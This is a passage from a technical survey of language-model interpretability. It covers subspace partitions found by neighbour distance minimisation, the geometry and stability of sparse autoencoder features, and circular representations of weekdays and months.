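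*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) makes this assumption testable. The test searches for a change of coordinates that puts two chosen functions of a network into separate blocks and everything else into a third. It first allows only reorderings of the coordinates, then rotations, then any invertible map that doesn't stretch the space too unevenly. If only the last kind of map succeeds, the functions are separable but not orthogonal, and a method like NDM would mix them. Unlike NDM, this test requires the researcher to choose the functions in advance.

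### Five known variables in GPT-2 Small

Researchers had already located where GPT-2 Small stores certain information in two tasks. In one, the model must complete the sentences about Mary and John with the name that appeared only once. In the other, it should continue sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. Huang and Hahn chose five places where the model has finished writing a variable but hasn't yet used it. They patched one subspace at a time from a prompt in which the names were swapped or the year ended in 01, and averaged the effect on the answer over 1,000 prompts.

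If a variable has a subspace to itself, patching that subspace should have a large effect and patching the others almost none. Huang and Hahn measure this with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. For S subspaces with effects Δ₁ to Δ_S,

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |Δᵢ − Δⱼ| / (2S Σᵢ Δᵢ).

G is 0 when all effects are equal and 1 − 1/S when only one of the S subspaces has a nonzero effect. For the starting year, NDM found 13 subspaces. Patching a 64-dimensional one lowered the probability of a valid answer by 29.7 percentage points. The next largest effect was 5.4 points and the others were between 0.3 and 1.9, so G is 0.72, where the maximum is 0.92. Huang and Hahn used examples like this to set 0.6 as the threshold for a good result.

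A partition could score well by having one huge subspace that holds nearly everything, so they also computed the coefficient after dividing each effect by the subspace's dimension. A partition could still do well on that score by packing most of the variance into a few dimensions, so they computed a third version with the effects divided by variance. In the table, the first number is for NDM and the second is for subspaces made from clusters of similar sparse autoencoder features. Layer numbers start at 0.

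| Variable | Raw effect | Per dimension | Per unit of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token, layer 4 | 0.89 / 0.60 | 0.89 / 0.44 | 0.90 / 0.60 |
| Position of repeated name, layer 6 | 0.71 / 0.61 | 0.72 / 0.41 | 0.83 / 0.67 |
| Position of repeated name, layer 8 | 0.63 / 0.73 | 0.70 / 0.39 | 0.38 / 0.54 |
| Repeated name, layer 8 | 0.50 / 0.74 | 0.55 / 0.31 | 0.79 / 0.54 |
| Starting year, layer 9 | 0.72 / 0.71 | 0.67 / 0.56 | 0.78 / 0.61 |
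| Mean | 0.69 / 0.68 | 0.71 / 0.42 | 0.74 / 0.59 |

Over all 15 scores, NDM averaged 0.71 and the clustered features 0.56. A random rotation with subspaces of the same sizes as NDM's averaged 0.21, as did the original coordinates. Two partitions based on principal components averaged 0.38 and 0.32.

NDM's lead over clustered features comes entirely from the two adjusted scores. The average raw effects are practically equal, and the clusters did better on both variables in layer 8. NDM's raw score of 0.50 for the repeated name is below Huang and Hahn's threshold. The clusters' score for that variable falls from 0.74 to 0.31 when measured per dimension, which suggests that the effect was concentrated in a large subspace that could hold much other information. NDM's advantage is confining a variable to fewer dimensions, which matters for interpreting the subspace or measuring distances inside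 it.

NDM's lowest score, 0.38 for position in layer 8, may be misleading. Nearly all activations in the most important subspace point the same way, and they become very long at the token that marks the end of a text. This probably inflates the variance, so dividing by it hides a real concentration.

The 0.71 is somewhat inflated, because Huang and Hahn tried 24 combinations of settings and reported the one that did best on these tests. The scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.71, with a median of 0.63. But they also tuned the clustered features on the tests, and 22 of the 24 NDM settings beat the best clusters, so the ranking seems reliable.

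It is less clear that GPT-2 has one natural partition for NDM to find. Merging thresholds of 0.04 and 0.05 both scored 0.71, although one gave 11 to 13 subspaces per layer and the other 12 to 15. The choice of text affected the score more. When Huang and Hahn replaced MiniPile, their usual collection, with OpenWebText, which resembles GPT-2's training data, the score for the best settings fell from 0.71 to 0.61. They suspect that MiniPile worked better because it is more diverse.

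Huang and Hahn's baselines grouped principal components by variance. Grouping them by mutual information would also have been a better test, because it would have shown how much the learned rotation adds. Truly independent orthogonal subspaces are uncorrelated, so each must be spanned by principal components of the activations unless some variances are exactly equal. In that ideal case, finding the subspaces only requires sorting the components into the right groups.

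The patching illusion is a smaller worry here than in a supervised search. NDM doesn't train its directions to change the output, and all the patches are in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider the illusion less likely.

### What people find in the subspaces

To interpret a subspace, Huang and Hahn project an activation onto it and look for other activations whose projections point in almost the same direction, usually with a cosine similarity above 0.85. They search about 1.2 million activations from 4,000 texts and read the matches to see what they have in common.

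One of their examples is the token "a" in a passage containing "under a different licence". In layer 4, where NDM found 11 subspaces, four of them gave clearly different matches:

- other occurrences of "a" (96 dimensions)
- tokens that came right after "under" (64 dimensions)
- tokens at about the same position in the text, around the 118th (32 dimensions)
- tokens in passages about licences or permission (32 dimensions)

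The four subspaces held the same kinds of information for other tokens. The evidence is strongest for the previous-token subspace, because patching it in the patching test reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 3.60 in log-odds, compared with 0.03 for the subspace with the next-largest effect. The subspaces for the current token and the position are weaker evidence of learned structure, since GPT-2 adds a vector for each at its input and even an untrained copy would contain both.

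Of the other seven subspaces, four hold the last few tokens in slightly different ways. Together with the current-token subspace, they take up 512 of the 768 dimensions. Another indicates that an uncommon token has already appeared in the text, and otherwise holds the current token. Huang and Hahn think NDM may have mixed two subspaces there. They could not interpret the remaining two, or four of the 13 in layer 9. They based all these interpretations on reading examples, and it is easy to see a common theme in texts that match for some other reason.

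### Answers from memory and from the prompt

For larger models, where researchers know less about where variables are located, Huang and Hahn wrote prompts that conflict with the model's memory. One prompt includes the statement that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, and later the model has to complete "Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in". It can answer "Physics" from memory or copy "Literature" from the prompt. Qwen2.5-1.5B copied from the prompt about 60% of the time.

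If both mentions of Planck are replaced with an invented name, the model can still copy the field but can't retrieve it from memory. Replacing only the first mention should disrupt copying, because the name in the question no longer matches the earlier one, but the model can still retrieve Planck's field from memory. Huang and Hahn patched activations from these altered prompts into the original prompt, one subspace at a time and at every token. They used 552 prizewinners for Qwen and 719 for Gemma-2-2B, all of whom the model could match with the right field.

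In a middle layer of Qwen, patching one 256-dimensional subspace from the prompts with two invented names made the model copy every time. Patching the same subspace from the prompts with one invented name did not change how often the model answered from memory. A 64-dimensional subspace affected only copying. Gemma also had subspaces with a strong effect on one behavior and a negligible effect on the other. In the random, unrotated and principal-component partitions, the two effects tended to rise and fall together.

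Huang and Hahn claim that these subspaces mediate the two routes to an answer, not that they contain the facts. A subspace that matters for copying might hold the name the model uses to find the earlier sentence, or just a signal that the name has occurred before. In the 256-dimensional subspace, activations for an economist's name matched those for other economists once the model had seen enough of the name to identify the person. This suggests the subspace does hold remembered facts, although Huang and Hahn had to lower the cosine threshold to 0.7 to find enough matches. They also selected the layer through preliminary patching and chose the settings based on the results those settings produced, and all the prompts were about Nobel Prizes.

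Blocks of Qwen's original, unrotated coordinates were already fairly independent, yet they did not separate the two routes as NDM's subspaces did. Low mutual information therefore doesn't guarantee that subspaces have different functions, and the evidence that NDM's subspaces do comes from the patching.

### Only distances inside a subspace can be semantic

As with distributed alignment search, the right angles between NDM's subspaces come from the orthogonal matrix R and would be there even if the activations were random noise, so they can't show that topic is more closely related to the previous token than to position. Comparing separately learned partitions, for example from layers 4 and 6, could show whether the model keeps a variable in the same subspace, but a large overlap wouldn't show that two meanings are related.

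Any semantic geometry must therefore lie inside the subspaces. NDM also tends to put related concepts into one subspace. On Huang and Hahn's account, "dog", "cat" and "inflation" belong together because they are mutually exclusive values of the current token. Concepts should also end up together when one implies the other. Huang and Hahn did not test whether a city's country and continent have separate subspaces, because the country determines the continent and NDM might merge them. By the same reasoning, "mammal" and "animal" would share a subspace, and any angle between them would lie inside it.

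Mutual exclusivity doesn't explain how concepts are arranged within a subspace. "Dog" excludes "cat" just as completely as it excludes "inflation", so exclusivity gives no reason to expect "dog" to be closer to "cat" than to "inflation". If NDM's subspaces do have a semantic arrangement, it comes from something that the theory behind the method doesn't cover.

Huang and Hahn's examples hint at such an arrangement. In the position subspace of layer 4, raising the cosine threshold from 0.85 to 0.99 left only tokens at very similar positions, so directions there follow the order of the text, at least over short distances. The token "John" matched other first names in one of the local-context subspaces but only "John" in another subspace, so first names evidently lie close together in the first and apart in the second. These are single examples, and the study didn't compare distances inside a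 subspace with categories fixed in advance.

The size of the blocks makes that comparison difficult. NDM starts with subspaces of at least 32 dimensions and only merges them, whereas eight dimensions were enough for Llama's weekdays. Huang and Hahn expect small variables such as sentiment to occupy tiny subspaces, which their partition can't isolate. A sentiment variable would share its block with something else, and distances in the block would reflect both. Huang and Hahn also tried starting with the whole space and splitting it repeatedly, which would allow smaller subspaces, but the results were no better and training took longer. They give other possible reasons why they couldn't interpret some subspaces, including too little training and the assumption that meaningful subspaces are orthogonal. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) learns many local regions, each with a few directions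 of its own, instead of a single partition for all activations.

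## Whether neighbouring sparse features mean similar things

Distributed alignment search and neighbour distance minimisation both make their subspaces orthogonal, but a sparse autoencoder doesn't constrain the angles between its feature directions. Training can therefore put the direction for "dog" near the one for "cat", near the one for "inflation", or near neither. If related features do end up near each other, we still need to find out whether the network or the autoencoder is responsible.

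### What a list of features leaves out

In *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, a 2024 post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Mendel imagines a perfect sparse autoencoder for a language model, described only by a list of 100 million features with an accurate account of what each one means and when it is active. Under the superposition hypothesis, someone with this list should be able to build a working replacement for the model's activations by giving the features any nearly orthogonal directions, perhaps with some allowance for which features occur together. Mendel expects the replacement to be less useful to the model, because the list omits where the directions lie. The decoder matrix would supply their locations, but it would explain them no better than the network's weights would.

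The clearest evidence is that the days of the week lie on a circle in the right order. Seven features could be described as "Monday" to "Sunday" in any arrangement. High cosines among the weekdays would be less surprising, because weekdays occur in similar contexts. The post also points out that UMAP plots of features contain many recognisable neighbourhoods, whereas an arbitrary arrangement would look random. Given the limits of such plots, this supports only the claim that nearby features tend to be related.

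Related features could be neighbours even if the model doesn't compute with features. Mendel imagines a space in which the distance between two sentences equals their difference in meaning. A sentence about blue boats would be close to sentences about other blue things and to sentences about other boats. To the extent that a sparse autoencoder works like a clustering algorithm, it would find "blue" and "boat" features and might describe the space well. But the clusters would result from how the space is organised, and a better theory might describe that organisation without mentioning features.

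### Parallelograms, lobes and the overall shape

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, studied the structure of dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B at three scales. At the smallest scale, they looked for parallelograms such as man, woman, king and queen, where the step from "man" to "woman" should equal the step from "king" to "queen". They also accepted trapezoids, in which the two steps are parallel but differ in length. They calculated the differences between all pairs of feature directions and clustered them with k-means, expecting each cluster to correspond to a relation, but at first they found mostly noise.

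To find out why, they turned to the model's activations for word pairs with known relations, such as countries and capitals. In the earliest layer, the direction along which the differences varied most turned out to follow word length. A made-up example shows how this spoils a parallelogram. Suppose the first two coordinates encode the country and whether the word is a capital, and the third is the number of letters:

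- Austria (0, 0, 7) and Vienna (0, 1, 6)
- Switzerland (1, 0, 11) and Bern (1, 1, 4)

The step from country to capital is (0, 1, −1) for Austria and (0, 1, −7) for Switzerland. The cosine similarity between these steps is 0.8, but removing the third coordinate makes them identical.

Li and colleagues removed such distractors with linear discriminant analysis, which keeps the directions where the differences vary a lot between relations and little within each relation. The clusters became much tighter, and the quadrilaterals came closer to parallelograms and trapezoids. But the method chooses the directions using the relation labels, so, like a linear probe, it can separate almost any grouping into tight clusters when there are fewer word pairs than dimensions. A convincing test would need shuffled labels or new word pairs, and the study used neither here. The improvement was also in the model's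 activations, not in the sparse features that the study first searched. The result shows that irrelevant directions can hide a relation, but it is weak evidence that sparse features form parallelograms.

The evidence is better at the middle scale, where Li and colleagues tested whether features that are active together also point in similar directions. They used a layer-12 dictionary of about 16,000 features, with an average of 41 active per token. They divided text from 50,000 documents into blocks of 256 tokens and recorded which features were active in each block. Their most successful measure of co-occurrence was the phi coefficient, which is the correlation between two yes-or-no variables. If two features are each active in 100 of 1,000 blocks and share 60 of them, phi is 0.56. If they were unrelated, they would share about 10 blocks and phi would be about 0.

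Li and colleagues clustered the features by phi and called the clusters lobes. When they used two lobes, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on ordinary English. Using three mainly split the English lobe into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers. They then clustered the same features by the cosines between their decoder directions and measured how well the two clusterings agreed. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above the average for shuffled labels. A classifier also predicted the lobes of held-out features from their directions, with accuracy 74 standard deviations above that for random directions.

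These figures rule out chance, but they are a poor measure of how strong the relationship is. Among 16,000 independent points, even a correlation of 0.1 would be more than 12 standard deviations from zero. The lobes also reflect topic more than similarity of meaning. "Dog" and "leash" occur in the same passages but belong to different categories, while two words for the same thing in different languages seldom share a passage. But Li and colleagues could check the code and mathematics categories against the documents' own labels, so the result does support a coarse link between direction and subject matter.

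At the largest scale, the study measured how the variance of the feature directions fell along successive principal components. It roughly followed a power law, with an exponent of −0.47 in layer 12 and about −0.25 in layers 0 and 24. If the law held exactly, the 100th component would have 11% of the first one's variance in layer 12 and about a third of it in the other two layers. Randomly drawn directions would have a much flatter spectrum. However, shuffling the descriptions among the features would leave the spectrum unchanged, so it can't show that neighbours have related meanings. Li and colleagues say they haven't explained why any of the three kinds of structure forms.

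### Would another dictionary have the same neighbours?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They matched the features one to one to maximize average cosine similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched the same counterpart, with cosine similarities of at least 0.7. The shared portion was 42% in dictionaries of about 32,000 features for the small model Pythia-160M, and 30% in dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B. When they compared nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others.

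Some of the unshared features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.87 out of 1. Its closest match in the other dictionary had an alignment of 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses. They also found that dictionaries trained with ReLU and a sparsity penalty agreed more than dictionaries that keep a fixed number of features active.

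A dictionary can reconstruct activations well without having settled on particular features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, a dictionary trained on 5 million tokens preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the reference, but only 2% of its features had a strict match in the reference. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

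In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, the most detailed reply to the seed problem, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on the same GPT-2 activations. They counted how often a feature from one dictionary reappeared in the others with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and the average was about 75%. Roughly 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, while 10% were unstable and reappeared in at most 5%. Zeroing a batch of stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than zeroing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features also tended to respond to spelling or punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

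Gerasimov and colleagues think many unstable features are different ways of describing the same subspace. In a synthetic test, they generated activations from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Autoencoders reliably recovered the other 80, but a feature for one of the 20 reappeared across runs only about a quarter of the time. A plane has no preferred axes, so each run can learn different directions and still reconstruct the activations.

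In GPT-2, a classifier trained to recognise unstable features from their directions in one dictionary worked almost as well on another, which suggests that the unstable features in both dictionaries come from the same part of the space. But that part is large. Its effective dimension, a count that gives less weight to directions the features barely use, was about 60% of the 768 available, and two random subspaces of that size would also overlap a great deal. The paper acknowledges that it hasn't shown that this mechanism explains every unstable feature.

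With more training, the unstable share fell but levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. ReLU dictionaries with a sparsity penalty had hardly any unstable features, but they explained 83% of the activations' variance with about 62 features active, while the standard dictionaries explained 89% with 64.

Stable features are necessary for stable geometry but don't guarantee it. A cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of 46°, so two features at right angles in one dictionary could both have accepted matches in another that point the same way. Most matches are probably closer than that, but counting them doesn't show whether the same features are neighbours in both dictionaries. Correlating the cosines among features in one dictionary with the cosines among their counterparts in the other would test this. Coarse lobes would probably be more consistent across dictionaries than fine distinctions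 between neighbours, because a subspace can recur even when the individual directions in it don't.

### Features can be close because they share a parent

Dictionaries of different sizes also divide the same activations into different features. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary has several narrow features where a smaller one has a single broad feature. In feature absorption, the broad feature remains but doesn't activate on some of the inputs it should cover. For example, a feature for words that start with L may not activate on "lion", because the feature for "lion" already includes the first-letter information.

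Both can result from the pressure to use few features at once. Suppose a model represents texts about the Golden Gate Bridge as s + g and texts about Alcatraz as s + z, where s stands for San Francisco and all three directions are orthogonal. A dictionary that can use two features per text can learn s, g and z separately. If it can use only one, its best choices are s + g and s + z, scaled to length one. These have a cosine of 0.5, so the features for the bridge and the island become neighbours even though the model's activations have not changed.

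Peng and colleagues call such mixtures "molecules" and the separate directions "atoms". They use the idea to explain why researchers at the AI company Anthropic found features for Alcatraz and other San Francisco landmarks close to the Golden Gate Bridge feature in a dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. If the explanation is right, these features should move apart as dictionaries get larger and can use more features at once.

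Peng and colleagues tested this in dictionaries for Gemini's embedding model, using words that begin with "a". The table shows how often the feature for "a" responded to words with four different beginnings.

| Features in dictionary | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 features, narrower features replaced the broad "a" feature for most of these words. The features for "ab" and "ap" contained 0.36 and 0.34 times the "a" direction, and this shared component alone adds 0.12 to the cosine between them. In the largest dictionary, the broad feature returned alongside separate features for the narrower groups. The median cosine among the 22 features for words starting with "a" fell from 0.144 at about 32,000 features to 0.008 at 131,072. Random directions in the same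 3,072 dimensions typically have cosines of about ±0.02, so these features had become about as close to orthogonal as random directions.

This result seriously challenges the idea that neighbouring features reveal how a model organises meanings, and goes against Mendel's expectation that better dictionaries would keep their rich arrangement. But it comes from a small group of spelling features in an embedding model. The dictionaries also differed in more than size, since the largest could use 128 features at once and the one with 32,000 features could use only 64. When Peng and colleagues let small dictionaries use as many features at once as the largest, the "a" feature no longer went missing at intermediate sizes. They also treat the largest dictionary's directions as the atoms when they analyse the smaller ones, which assumes that those directions won't split further.

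If the features do become orthogonal, the relations between meanings move from the angles between features to which features are active together. Texts about the bridge and the island still activate the same San Francisco feature, and their activations still have a cosine of 0.5. In their largest Gemini dictionary, Peng and colleagues found 114,762 pairs in which one feature's activity nested inside another's, including a chain from food to potatoes to hash browns.

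Even with an ideal dictionary, the angles within such a family could vary. Peng and colleagues show that one can add some of the child's strength to the parent and subtract the corresponding amount of the parent's direction from the child. In the example above, s + g equals 1.5s + (g − 0.5s). This version keeps the same two features active on the same texts and rebuilds the activations equally well, but it raises the cosine between the bridge and island features from 0 to 0.2. Their theorem for hierarchies therefore guarantees that a large enough dictionary recovers which texts each common feature is active on, but not the feature's direction.

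### Nested activity without nested meanings

It may be safer, then, to compare features by the inputs that activate them. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2026) treats both a human concept and a feature as a set of inputs and examines when the two can match. A ReLU feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so a single feature can pick out a concept only if a flat boundary can separate all the concept's examples from every other input. Several features together can pick out a concept with a more complicated boundary, as long as no other inputs lie in the region between the concept's examples.

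This geometry can produce a hierarchy that isn't in the data. Zhang and colleagues trained autoencoders on overlapping clusters in a plane, with no parent-child relations between them. For each cluster, they found the region where all the features that cover it are active. The regions for inner clusters contained 92–95% of their outer neighbours, but those for outer clusters contained only 70–73% of their inner neighbours. Judged by feature activity alone, the inner clusters looked like parents of the outer ones. This plausibly happens because one side of a flat boundary extends without limit, so a feature that covers the middle also covers whatever lies beyond it in that direction.

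On Gemma-2-2B, the same study used a hierarchy of spellings, in which words beginning with "st" are a subset of those beginning with "s". For each group of words, it took the most selective feature that was active on at least 70% of them. Across 36 dictionaries, the features' activity was properly nested for only 0.8% of the 58,104 nested pairs of groups. Both groups often had the same feature. The weekdays had their own features, but these mostly lay outside the feature for time.

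Starting from the features gave a better result. When a feature was active mostly where another, fairly specific feature was also active, the second had the more general meaning in 70% of cases, as when a Reuters feature fell within a news media feature. However, most features did not fall within such a specific feature, and 87% of them fell within one that was active on a wide range of tokens. The dictionaries therefore contain semantic hierarchies, but not necessarily the ones people would look for.

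Zhang and colleagues also question the usual account of absorption, in which a child feature takes over part of its parent. In one dictionary, the feature for "s" missed 682 words that began with that letter, and a feature for the fragment "st" responded to 306 of them. But the "st" feature also responded to "st" inside longer strings. In nearly all cases of absorption, each feature was sometimes active when the other was not. The two features may often represent overlapping concepts, neither of which exactly matches the human one.

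### Structure without training

Heap and colleagues found that many sparse features from untrained transformers had descriptions as accurate as those from trained models. They suggest that the text may already have a sparse structure that random layers preserve, or that the layers may create some of it. The trained and untrained models were easier to tell apart at small sizes.

Counting how often features reappear across seeds is only a partial test, but it can expose a problem that automatic descriptions miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a randomly initialised GPT-2, few features were stable across seeds, though their descriptions could still score well. In the trained model, a large share of features were stable.

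This evidence doesn't settle whether the arrangement of stable features comes from training. Even in an untrained transformer, attention mixes the vectors of words in the same passage, so features for words that often occur together might come to share a direction. Running Li and colleagues' comparison on an untrained Gemma would show how much of the agreement between co-occurrence and cosine similarity arises this way. Their random directions are an easier baseline to beat because no autoencoder has fitted them to activations.

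### Each architecture favours certain shapes

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) raises the concern that an autoencoder finds only the kind of geometry its encoder allows. ReLU autoencoders, and a variant called JumpReLU that gives each feature its own threshold, can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates it from the rest. TopK autoencoders, which keep the k strongest features, can separate concepts that lie at different angles from the origin. But they use the same number of features for every input, which suits concepts that all occupy the same number of dimensions.

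Suppose a model represents weak, moderate and strong sentiment at 1, 2 and 3 along a single direction. A ReLU feature can respond to strong sentiment alone, or to moderate and strong sentiment together, but not to moderate sentiment alone, because that would need both a lower and an upper threshold. TopK can't separate the three points by angle either, because they all lie at the same angle. A researcher who saw no feature for moderate sentiment might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't distinguish it.

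Hindupur and colleagues tested the argument on synthetic data and on real activations, and found that the standard autoencoder designs missed concepts that violated their assumptions. They built a new autoencoder, SpaDE, that recovered concepts the others had missed. However, choosing the right design requires some knowledge of the geometry that the autoencoder is supposed to discover. A more general safeguard is to try several designs and trust the structure that they share. Gerasimov and colleagues found a large set of features that were stable across seeds in every design they tried, but they did not compare one design with another.

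*Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examines how much the encoder rearranges activations. It compares clusters of activations for months, weekdays and chemical elements with the corresponding clusters of feature strengths. The differences range from 0.15 for weekdays in one model to 0.63 for elements in another, where 0 means the same shape apart from position, size and rotation. But the paper first compresses both sets with UMAP, which may have caused some of the rearrangement.

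*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) shows more directly that design affects the angles. Take two features with directions d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), each active with strength 1. Their sum is (1.6, 0.8). If the encoder has to use the decoder's directions, it measures the first feature as 1.6 instead of 1, because the second feature adds 0.6. Training can remove this error by pushing the directions towards a right angle. If the encoder can have its own directions, it can use (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25), which recover both strengths exactly, so nothing forces the decoder directions apart.

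Costa and Tolooshams trained both kinds of autoencoder on activations from Pythia-160M, using four different rules for choosing the active features. When the encoder and decoder shared their directions, features that were often strongly active together tended to be nearly orthogonal. With separate directions, more of these pairs had positive cosine similarity. Related features in the same model can therefore appear close together or far apart depending on how the autoencoder is designed.

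They propose a measure of interaction that takes account of use as well as angle:

effective interference = cosine × how often both features are active × average product of their strengths when they are

Two features with a cosine of 0.6 that are never active together have an effective interference of zero. In the example above, both features are active, and their overlap contributes 1.2 of the 3.2 squared length of their sum. In the trained autoencoders with separate encoders, these overlap terms, taken in absolute value, amounted to 40–50% of the average squared length of the reconstructions. Effective interference doesn't show whether overlapping features have related meanings, and Costa and Tolooshams say it isn't evidence about the model's behaviour either.

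A decoder cosine is ambiguous for the same reason. A high value may mean that two features are alternatives, such as "dog" and "cat", or that they often contribute to the same activation. Features with a low cosine may still be related, since Bhalla and colleagues found that autoencoders can scatter a single curved concept over many features in a way that hides its shape. The cosine also doesn't show whether two features have similar effects on the output.

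Li and colleagues found their lobes in Gemma dictionaries with separate encoders and decoders, the arrangement in which Costa and Tolooshams found that features used together can stay close. The two findings don't directly conflict, because Li and colleagues counted features as occurring together if they were active anywhere in the same 256 tokens, whereas the pressure towards right angles applies to features active on the same token. Training a dictionary with a shared encoder and decoder on the same Gemma activations would show whether the lobes depend on keeping the two separate.

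## Concepts that form curves, and how sparse autoencoders break them up

The days of the week form a cycle, which a single direction can't represent because a straight line would put Monday and Sunday at opposite ends even though they are adjacent. A circle in a plane keeps them adjacent, but then the whole circle represents the concept. A sparse autoencoder describes activations with single directions, so it has to represent the circle in pieces.

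### Circles of weekdays and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for such shapes in the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders. Any two unrelated quantities can be plotted in a plane, so they first had to define what makes a feature truly multidimensional. They call a feature reducible if shifting and rotating the axes can split it into two simpler parts that are either statistically independent, as latitude and longitude roughly are, or never active together, as when each breed of dog has its own direction. A feature that allows neither split is irreducible.

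A circle is irreducible because its two coordinates depend on each other. On a unit circle, if the first is 1, the second must be 0, and if the first is 0, the second must be 1 or −1. Rotating the axes doesn't remove this dependence, because a circle centered at the origin stays the same when rotated.

Real activations never fit a definition exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. The separability index is the lowest mutual information between the two coordinates over 1,000 rotations. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fall within a thin band around any straight line. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index. If the seven days of the week were isolated points, they would fail a strict version of the test, because a line can run through two of them and miss the other five, giving a mixture index of 2/7, or 29%. A circle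 with points all the way round has a mixture index of about 22%. Whether the days form an irreducible feature therefore depends partly on whether other points lie between them.

Engels and colleagues sorted about 25,000 features from GPT-2 Small into 1,000 clusters by the angles between their decoder directions. They then rebuilt activations from the features in one cluster at a time and plotted the principal components. In the roughly 500 clusters they inspected, they found circles for weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century, each with its values in order. These clusters ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on a combination of the two scores. The circles appeared in the second and third components. The first component measured how strongly the features responded, and the circle widened along it, so the full shape was more like a cone.

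Chance can't explain the order of the months, even though inspecting hundreds of plots makes false discoveries more likely. Ignoring rotations and reflections, there are 360 ways to arrange seven points around a circle and about 20 million ways to arrange twelve. The search found the days of the week and the months again in Mistral 7B, along with a "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and a "winter" between December and January. It found no other obvious example among about 2,000 Mistral clusters. Engels and colleagues don't know whether such shapes are rare, whether others have more than two dimensions, or whether their clustering method missed them.

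### Moving an activation to another day

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues asked them questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions, and Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 has both circles but correctly answered 8 and 10, about as many as expected from guessing.

In the two larger models, the researchers fitted a plane in which the activations for the starting day came as close as possible to a circle. They then moved the activation to another day's ideal position on that circle and set everything outside the plane to its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as patching the entire layer.

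The plane found by clustering Mistral's features also worked, although nobody had selected its directions for these questions. At layer 8, where both planes came from, it put the intended answer ahead of the original by an average of 2.01 in log-odds, compared with 2.58 for the fitted plane. At layer 6, the clustered plane still put the intended answer ahead by 2.32, while the fitted plane had no effect. This is good evidence that an unsupervised decomposition can find a plane that later layers use.

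The experiment doesn't show that the model adds days by moving around the circle. Feucht and colleagues found circles in Llama-3.1-8B too, but that model added weekdays and months in base 10. Engels and colleagues also tried positions inside and outside the circle in Mistral. The answer depended mainly on the angle, but a network that looked up the nearest day would produce much the same pattern.

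### Activations as sums of points on curves

Bhalla and colleagues extend the linear representation hypothesis to concepts with such shapes. They call the set of activations for the values of one concept a manifold, and write an activation as

x = Σ_{i∈S} f_i(m_i).

Here S is the small set of concepts present in the input, m_i is the point on concept i's manifold that represents its value, and f_i maps that point to a vector in activation space. For a text about a hot Tuesday, the activation would include one point from a temperature curve and one from the weekday circle. If every manifold is a ray from the origin, the formula reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. Bhalla and colleagues call this model an additive mixture of manifolds. They use it to analyse autoencoders and don't claim that all networks satisfy it.

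A manifold can have fewer dimensions than the space it spans. A circle is one-dimensional because a single angle specifies any position on it, but it spans a two-dimensional plane, so an autoencoder needs at least two directions to reconstruct it.

To find manifolds in Llama-3.1-8B, Bhalla and colleagues wrote prompts that varied one concept at a time and plotted the principal components of the activations at layer 19. Temperatures and ages formed lines, weekdays a circle, and years a helix. About 900 colours formed a bowl-shaped surface, with hue varying around it and lightness varying along the other dimension. Nearby points had similar meanings, though the researchers judged this from plots and didn't test the distances against a chance baseline.

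### Capture, shattering and dilution

Suppose the seven weekdays are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. Neighbouring days are 51° apart, so the cosine between their directions is 0.62. The cosine is −0.22 for days two steps apart and −0.90 for days three steps apart. An autoencoder can represent this circle in at least three ways.

In capture, the same small group of features represents all seven days of the week. Two features along the axes of the plane are enough, and neither stands for a particular day. Feature strengths can't be negative, so the autoencoder has to add a constant of −1 to both coordinates of the reconstruction. Monday, at (1, 0), then has strengths of 2 and 1, and Tuesday, at (0.62, 0.78), has strengths of 1.62 and 1.78.

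In shattering, each day has its own feature, which points at that day. In dilution, several overlapping features respond to each day. For example, the feature that points at Tuesday might also respond to Monday and Wednesday, so three features together reconstruct each day.

| | Capture | Shattering | Dilution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features for the whole circle | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Features active on each day | 2 | 1 | 3 |
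| Days on which each feature is active | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Pairs of features ever active together | 1 of 1 | 0 of 21 | 14 of 21 |
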